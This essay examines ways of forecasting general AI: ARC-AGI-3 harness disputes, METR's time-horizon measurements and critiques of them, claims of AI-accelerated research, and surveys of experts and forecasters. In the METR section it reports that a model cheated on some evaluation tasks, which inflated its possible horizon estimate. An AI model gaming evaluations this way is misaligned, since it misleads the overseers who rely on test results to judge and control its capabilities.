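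OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that these scores came from different harnesses, and admitted that TNW's first report had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. TNW also noted that Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", so remembering the game apparently mattered more than thinking harder about each move.

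However, TNW's headline goes too far. Sol had the same two settings in OpenAI's July experiment and scored only 38.3%, so the settings alone can't explain 99.9%. This comparison is also inexact, because Sol played the public games and Astra played the semi-private ones. The harness also gave no hints about the games. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago when they play, so the Provider Adapter harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with people. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, and someone who expects a general intelligence to decide for itself what to write down can reasonably prefer it.

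Both results show that Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. In the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median human solver on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it learned to win. The result is more limited as evidence of generality, because the games are closed worlds in which the same action in the same position always has the same effect, and Astra doesn't have to remember what it learned days earlier.

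Counting actions also leaves out part of Chollet's own definition, which includes everything a player learned beforehand as well as the experience needed inside the game. A human tester has played a few games and lived for some decades, while a model may have practised on any number of similar games during training. The foundation published 25 games for anyone to try, and a developer could generate thousands more like them. OpenAI says that its changes to the harness do not specifically target the benchmark, but outsiders still don't know what was in the training data. They therefore know the model's skill but only a small part of the experience that Chollet's definition divides it by.

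### Scores and real work

A study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives clear reason for caution about programming scores. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, established projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most chose a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in. Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer when allowed to use it, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

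Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve more than 60% of SWE-bench Verified at the time. That score is compatible with the programmers taking longer when they used AI, because they knew their projects thoroughly and had high standards, so they spent time reading and correcting AI suggestions and rejected more than half of them. With only 16 people, the size of the slowdown was quite uncertain (the 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% longer), and the result might not apply to beginners or to people working on unfamiliar code.

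METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but reported in February 2026 that many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason, presumably tasks on which AI would have helped a lot. AI appeared to cut the time tasks took by 18% among programmers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% among new recruits, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore poor evidence about later systems, although the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

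OpenAI's audit found that the tests in SWE-bench Verified failed some good work, and a METR study published in March 2026 found that they also passed work that wasn't good enough. METR asked maintainers of some of the projects to review nearly 300 repairs written by AI. The maintainers would have refused about half of those that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for their tendency to refuse some human repairs too. The study doesn't show that half of the repairs were useless, because the AI systems could not get comments and try again, as a human programmer normally would.

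Mathematicians' use of AI in research has grown quickly. *AI in math* reports that 4% of new mathematics papers posted online in April 2026 acknowledged using AI, and 25% did in August. About 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI, and an acknowledgement doesn't show how good the help was. But researchers have little reason to keep using a tool that wastes their time.

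*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a new test that is closer to research than the old FrontierMath. It uses 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026, so the answers could not have been in the training data. A system can spend $300 on each problem and must write its proof in Lean, the proof-checking language. Astra, which had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solved only two of the problems (3%), though most professional mathematicians have never solved an Erdős problem.

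### When a barrier falls

ARC was designed so that training could not produce a high score, and models now score at least 95% on its first two versions. This could mean that its grid puzzles never required general intelligence, or that the models are becoming general. The scores alone don't support one reading over the other, but other evidence can.

Passing a test that narrow programs can also pass is only weak evidence of general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, which trained only on ARC tasks. The company says it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks after about four hours on a single chip. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that result from a similar approach. These results support sceptics who doubt that a high ARC-AGI-1 score shows general ability.

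Results from particular techniques on ARC-AGI-2 do not so far support forecasts of general machine intelligence. Cognizant's model solved only about 17% of the tasks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger got 13.33% on the public tasks with a program that has no neural network. That is remarkable for a program that costs a tiny fraction of a cent per task, but it is far below 95%. Cognizant's engineers also designed their model around the layout of the grids, so some of the understanding was theirs. Astra is a general-purpose model that also writes software and proves theorems.

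The first scores on a new test are also informative because developers have had no time to prepare their models for it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the grids of ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. People who can do the grids can generally learn the games too, so Sol's higher score seems to reflect skill at grids rather than the broad ability Chollet wanted to measure. The harness caused part of the gap, but even with better memory Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. Astra succeeded six months after the games appeared, which left time for preparation. If the next version differs from ARC-AGI-3 as much as ARC-AGI-3 differed from the grids, and new models do well on it in the first week, preparation will be a much less plausible explanation.

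A developer could get a more direct answer by training a model without any puzzles or games and then testing it on ARC-AGI-3. If the model still scored near 99.9%, practice on similar games could not explain the score. A score near zero would give sceptics a good case that OpenAI had obtained the skill through such practice, as Chollet described. The experiment would be expensive, and so far only the companies that build the largest models could run it.

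## Can trends in AI performance be extended to a date?

A benchmark score shows what a system could do when it was tested. Forecasters who want a date plot a series of scores over time and extend the trend to the level they care about. Brooks used to extrapolate in a similar way. When he ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, he had to help raise money for more than 90 research groups, and he showed sponsors how much storage they could get in an iPod for $400 or less: 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. Then he extended the series and asked what people would do with all that memory in their pockets.

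Brooks calls the expectation that exponential growth will continue "exponentialism". His example in MIT Technology Review in 2017 was the iPod. If the storage in a $400 iPod had kept doubling every year for another ten years, it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes and cost much more than $400. The growth had stopped because the device could already hold any reasonable person's music, photos and videos, so nobody had a reason to pay for more. Brooks thought people were making the same mistake about deep learning, whose success he regarded as an isolated event that had taken thirty years to achieve.

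His article also contains a counterexample, Moore's Law, which held for about fifty years, although the doubling time gradually stretched from one year to more than two. Anyone who had dismissed it as exponentialism after the first decade would have been wrong for the next four decades. The iPod figures looked just as good in 2007 as Moore's did in 1975, so the early part of a curve doesn't show whether the growth will last.

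A forecaster needs more than a good fit to get a date from a trend. The measure must keep tracking the ability in question, the inputs that produced the growth (money, computers and researchers) must keep growing, and the process must keep working in the same way.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend people most often extend is METR's. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The graph's vertical axis shows the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. This is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

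METR starts with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that skilled people typically made about four timed attempts at each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow person doesn't affect the average much. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable human times and relied on an expert's figure. Each model then tries each task about six times.

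The next step is to fit a curve for each model. If p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people t minutes, METR assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here α is higher for more capable models, and β shows how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. If α is 4.9 and β is 0.7, the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. If the same model must have an 80% chance of success, the left side is 1.39 and the horizon falls to about 32 minutes.

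Finally, METR plots the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. If log₂ of the horizon rises by 1 every 200 days, the horizon doubles every 200 days.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
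| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from METR (2026), which re-estimated its models in January on a larger set of tasks. It corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current values differ somewhat. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

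The January figures gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, down from 109 days with the old tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, and that this changed the trend slightly.

### From 16 hours to a month

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, at 16 hours or more. A task that takes a person a working month of 167 hours is about 10.4 times as long as a 16-hour task, so a model would complete it half the time after about 3.4 more doublings. Those would take about 10 months at 89 days each, 13.5 months at the four months each given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and 22 months at 196 days each. Counting from spring 2026, a model would reach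 that level in early 2027, mid-2027 or early 2028, respectively.

The calculation's starting point is uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is about 3.6 doublings, more than the gap between 16 hours and a month of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

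Cheating makes the longest time horizons even harder to interpret. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the model's horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours, already past the one-month mark, if it counted them as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

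Cautious extrapolations have sometimes predicted too little progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. Mythos Preview passed the lower figure by May.

Even a precise date for the month-long task would apply only to self-contained computer tasks that a program can mark, not to general intelligence. A machine could complete a month of such work and still, by the next job, forget everything it had learned, or be unable to carry a parcel up unfamiliar steps. Someone who wants a date for AGI also has to say how long a horizon would be enough, which can't be inferred from the trend. Requiring a year of work instead of a month would add 3.6 doublings, or between 10 and 23 months at the same three rates.

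### Does the horizon measure the right thing?

A 50% success rate looks too low for work such as accounting. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that one broken task could distort the result. It also says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the same at higher levels. If that is right, requiring a higher success rate delays the forecast date but doesn't change the growth rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, two doublings below 16 hours, which would take between 6 and 13 months at the rates above.

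A 50% horizon is also an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks the model would reliably complete would get more use out of it than "50%" suggests.

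METR largely concedes that its tasks are too tidy. The tasks require no knowledge of earlier conversations or of a company's existing code, so METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster. AI agents did worse on messier tasks in the original study, and their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic test. METR found similar exponential growth in other subjects, but from very different starting points.

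METR has also tried to fix the shortage of long tasks. In January it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31. METR (2026) reported that by February it had nearly run out of tasks that the best models could not do. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next attempt. Newsroom America, relaying a magazine's account, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially while models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement.

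Uncertainty in the human times affects the estimated horizons more than the estimated speed of growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Because it would move them all equally, it would not change the slope of the trend line, and would shift the date of the month-long task by only 1.2 doubling times. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to abler people, whose faster times would make those tasks look too short. This could change the slope, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check for it.

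Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. It can't explain the growth since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, both lie above that stretch. The horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes between them, doubling about every 113 days.

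Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but it is harder to say whether that growth will continue. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that none exists, and the iPod figures showed no slowing either.

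### A straight line on the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, gives a second trend. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In a later analysis with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, so growth had sped up once and then continued at roughly the same pace.

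Naam says that about five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would therefore mean three doublings, or one every four months. This fits METR's recent figures, but it isn't independent evidence, because the five-point rule comes from the same models. Whether progress looks exponential depends on the scale. The same progress makes a straight line on Epoch AI's chart and an exponential curve on METR's when METR plots its horizons in hours on a linear scale.

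Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the doubt about whether equal steps on the index are equal gains in ability extends to every measure of AI, so nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially. Measuring in hours doesn't avoid the problem. Hours are real units, but an hour is a fixed amount of time, not of difficulty, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows. Lewis's objection also applies to pessimists who say that AI has hit a wall, because that claim needs a scale too.

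The lack of a theory of what one unit of ability is matters less when the forecast is about something specific. A company that wants to hand over month-long programming jobs doesn't need such a theory to ask when a model will be able to do them.

### Could one narrow skill be enough?

Some people think a forecast of general intelligence needs only one of these trends to continue. Much of AI research consists of writing programs and running experiments on computers, which current AI models do relatively well. If AI systems could take over this research, they might develop the learning methods or robot controllers that are still missing. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict "many years of progress at the current rate being compressed into months".

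This argument avoids the first-step fallacy because it includes an explanation of how the remaining steps would get done. It also reverses Brooks's warning, since a change in the process would make the curve steeper.

How much steeper depends on the work that AI can't do. If AI makes a fraction f of research work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

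If AI did 60% of research work 10 times faster, research as a whole would go about 2.2 times faster. If AI did that 60% instantly, research would still go only 2.5 times faster, because researchers would have to spend their time on the other 40%. A large speed-up therefore requires AI to do nearly all of the work, including choosing what to study and noticing that a result is wrong.

The effect also depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first generation takes twelve months. If each generation needs the same amount of work, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and an unlimited number would fit into two years, though no physical process could keep halving its time forever. If each generation needs twice as much work as the last, they all take twelve months. If each needs three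 times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. People who agree that AI is speeding up research can therefore still disagree about whether progress will keep accelerating.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The measure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027.

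METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines Anthropic's internal data from outside the company. thezvi quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them rather than working alone.

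Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, so the report deserves more weight than a press release. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The report also drew on surveys of Anthropic's staff, although METR (2026) had found in May that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Naam adds that much of the acceleration visible from outside came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, which a company can do only once.

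OpenAI's figures are also self-reported, but more detailed. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing to keep their coding agents for three months.

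Researchers who would pay that much presumably find the agents useful. Yet Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of improvement. Both can be true if AI speeds up much of the work but people still have to do the parts that limit overall progress.

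Ramez Naam, a technology writer, uses the same OpenAI data to argue that charts of AI time horizons overstate the length of the tasks AI can do in real work. After allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons that forecasters derive from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Differences in human speed could explain part of this gap, because an expert in a field may do a task up to ten times as fast as the general programmers whom METR timed. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. That is about two doublings, which would delay a forecast by well under a year at recent rates.

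Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's published percentages give this some support. If METR's logistic curve is drawn through the two March figures and then through the two October ones, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to about 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. The 80% values are rough, because each curve rests on two points and these values lie far below both. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much more likely to complete a long task without becoming much more dependable on short ones. If so, METR was too optimistic, at least for real research, in expecting stricter horizons to grow as fast as the 50% one.

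METR's November 2026 tests suggest which parts of research will be hardest to hand over to AI. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for choosing research questions than for programming, because developers can't quickly check whether a question is good. That makes judgement the most likely bottleneck, though this weakness might not last, since models improved a great deal at long research tasks between March and October.

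### What money, computing and power could do

Even without a change in how research works, the trend depends on spending. Mother Jones notes that recent gains came with huge investments of money and computing power that may not continue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This revenue helps pay for more computers, but it can't grow eightfold a year for long. Starting from an illustrative $100 billion, two years at that rate would bring it to $6.4 trillion, about a fifth of the American economy.

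People disagree about how much of the recent acceleration is due to spending. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. Both may be right, because a company also spends money on researchers, data and small experiments. If Imas and Garicano are right, progress should slow when growth in spending slows.

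Reinforcement learning may already have temporarily sped up the growth of time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that they were growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing. A company that spends 1% of its computing on a promising method can easily increase that tenfold. At 50%, the share can at most double, so any larger increase requires buying more computers.

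A shortage of electricity could have a similar effect, since companies can order chips faster than anyone can build power stations and grid connections for them. Suppose the computing used for AI has quadrupled every year while the horizon doubled every four months, and a power shortage then limits computing to doubling each year. If each doubling of computing still lengthens the horizon by as much, the horizon's doubling time rises to eight months, and AI reaches month-long tasks in 27 months instead of 13.5. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference. METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in computing, data or algorithms for the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and its view had changed several times as it learned more.

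A limit of this kind would slow the growth, as happened with Moore's Law, but not end it abruptly. Growth in the iPod's storage ended abruptly because buyers had enough. Buyers of AI seem far from that point, since a system that can do a week's work is worth more to them than one that can do an hour's. Investors could still end the growth quickly if they stopped expecting the revenue.

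## What do surveys of experts say, and how much do they tell us?

Anyone who predicts the date of AGI by extending a trend has to decide how far the trend must go and what might interrupt it. In surveys, experts make those decisions themselves and are asked only for the date they arrive at.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes one of the first such surveys to attract wide attention. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people: participants in conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI, members of Greece's AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. They asked when the chance of a machine that could work in most human professions at least as well as a typical person would reach 50%, and when it would reach 90%. The 170 people who replied put the 50% date at around 2040 to 2050 and the 90% date at 2075. The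 2050 date in MIRI's reply to Brooks came from the most cited authors, only 29 of whom answered.

### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run a larger series since 2016, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It contacts everyone it can reach who recently published at two leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in six leading conferences and journals. It asks some of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks others about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. It tells both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

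Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the dates for the first three rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The dates for the fourth come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Answers collected | Researchers | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
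| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(The title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the size of the latest round. The page calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the previous round had about 1,200 more.)

AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers in September 2026. Researchers gave those answers two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a one-hour time horizon. People often quote even older answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), an April review of the field, gives the 2047 date as the result of the most recent large survey. That date comes from answers researchers gave when GPT-4, with a time horizon of a few minutes, was the leading model.

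### Why are the two dates so far apart?

The surveyed researchers put full automation of labor (FAOL) 75 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2016, 104 years after it in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Yet FAOL should arrive with HLMI or soon afterwards, because an occupation consists largely of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. AI Impacts chose at random who got which question, with 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL in 2023, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

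Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point out two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a world war might therefore give FAOL a later date. But disruption would have to be very likely to explain the whole gap. The pooled chance of HLMI was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so it was perhaps 30% by 2037, when the chance of FAOL was only 10%. If the two events are the same, respondents must have thought there was about a two-in-three chance that some disaster would prevent it, and it is hard to believe that many of them did.

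The other difference is that people who got the FAOL question had to estimate beforehand when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go, and put a date on that. Someone who has just said that machines won't be able to replace nursery teachers until 2100 can hardly date the automation of all occupations to 2050. People who got the HLMI question weren't asked about occupations first, and may have pictured typical tasks instead of the hardest ones. If so, the FAOL date is the more considered answer to nearly the same question. AI Impacts could test this by asking half the respondents about occupations before the HLMI question.

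Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility. Replacing every worker would take much longer than building machines that could do so, because of laws, unions and the cost of the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that the FAOL estimate requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question told people to assume the opposite. Since specialists who review forecasts misread the question in this way, busy researchers may have done so too.

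Measuring the gap in years also makes it look larger. The pooled chance of HLMI rises from 10% to 50% over 20 years, or two percentage points a year, while the chance of FAOL takes 79 years to rise as much, or about half a point a year. If a change in wording lowered everyone's estimates by 10 points, the forecast date would be about five years later for HLMI and about twenty years later for FAOL.

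AI Impacts got a date in a third way, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. But machines can't do every task until the slowest area is finished, and 19 years is the projection for an area in the middle, so this doesn't show that the HLMI date is right.

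### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also asked for answers in two forms. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought the chance of the event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A person with settled beliefs would give matching answers either way. In 2023, the researchers who named years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities.

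One possible reason is that asking for the year by which an event has a 90% chance of happening makes it sound certain to happen eventually, while asking for its chance within ten years lets people simply write a small number. The published date of 2047 combines two groups whose answers differ by a factor of two.

Three points are not a complete forecast, so AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers. It uses the gamma distribution, in which the relative probability that the event happens t years from now is

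t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ)

A computer fits a gamma curve to the three points as closely as possible by choosing k, which sets the curve's shape, and θ, which stretches it. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 4% chance within 10 years, 9% within 20 and 20% within 50. The simplest gamma curve, with k equal to 1, fits these answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after 155 years. If the answers had been 6%, 11% and 25%, the curve would have reached 50% after 120 years. Changing the answers by two to five percentage points therefore moves the date by 35 years, although the researcher gave no opinion about what happens beyond 50 years. Every gamma curve also approaches 100%, so none can represent the view that there is a real chance HLMI will never happen.

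AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year and looks for the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year can be one that no respondent would have chosen. If 45% of respondents are certain of HLMI by 2045, and the rest give it a 5% chance by then and 10% by 2070, the average is about 48% in 2045 and 50.5% in 2070. The pooled date then falls in the 2060s, later than the first group expects and much earlier than the second does. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts and released the code, so others can try different methods.

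The changes from one round to the next are more trustworthy than the dates, because AI Impacts keeps the questions almost identical and most of these distortions affect every round. Researchers as a group did come to expect HLMI sooner. In 2023, even those who named probabilities expected it in 34 years, while the combined group had expected it in 37 years a year earlier.

### Will the panel agree that AGI exists?

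The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has collected more recent answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's panel (LEAP), which answers monthly surveys and includes computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments.

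The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. It defines AGI as a system that outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, but the system need not match people in mainly physical ones. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

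It would be a mistake to set this 2050 beside AI Impacts' 2042 as though both were dates for an even chance. The LEAP date applies only if the panel agrees at some point this century, so the chance of agreement by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. (This is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.)

Whether panellists agree that AGI exists is also a different question from whether it does. They might go on denying that a machine is AGI for years after it meets the definition, or an impressive demonstration might persuade most of them too early. But the institute can check forecasts about agreement by holding a vote. Nobody could score a forecast about AGI itself without first settling whether AGI had arrived, and people already disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies.

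In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of this scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But a reader pointed out that the survey had asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled each scenario, so the percentages are predicted shares of the panel rather than probabilities.

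One expert might be sure that panellists will disagree about 2030, with 23% of them calling progress rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist will call it rapid, and that otherwise none will. Both would answer 23%, but the first doesn't expect the rapid scenario to happen, so nobody can work out the probability of that scenario from such answers. The institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) was still repeating the old version on his blog in December.

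The 2026 question about AGI is better, since it does ask for a probability, though still the probability of a vote.

In the same survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. If Naam's figure of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview is right, that model had already passed both forecasts by 8 May, when the survey was nearly over.

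Metaculus, a website where anyone can make and revise forecasts, doesn't have this delay. According to Grace and colleagues, its median date for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800. The two questions have different physical as well as intellectual requirements. The stronger system must, among other things, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, while the weaker one can do all its tests on a computer, so part of the four-year gap reflects forecasts about robotics.

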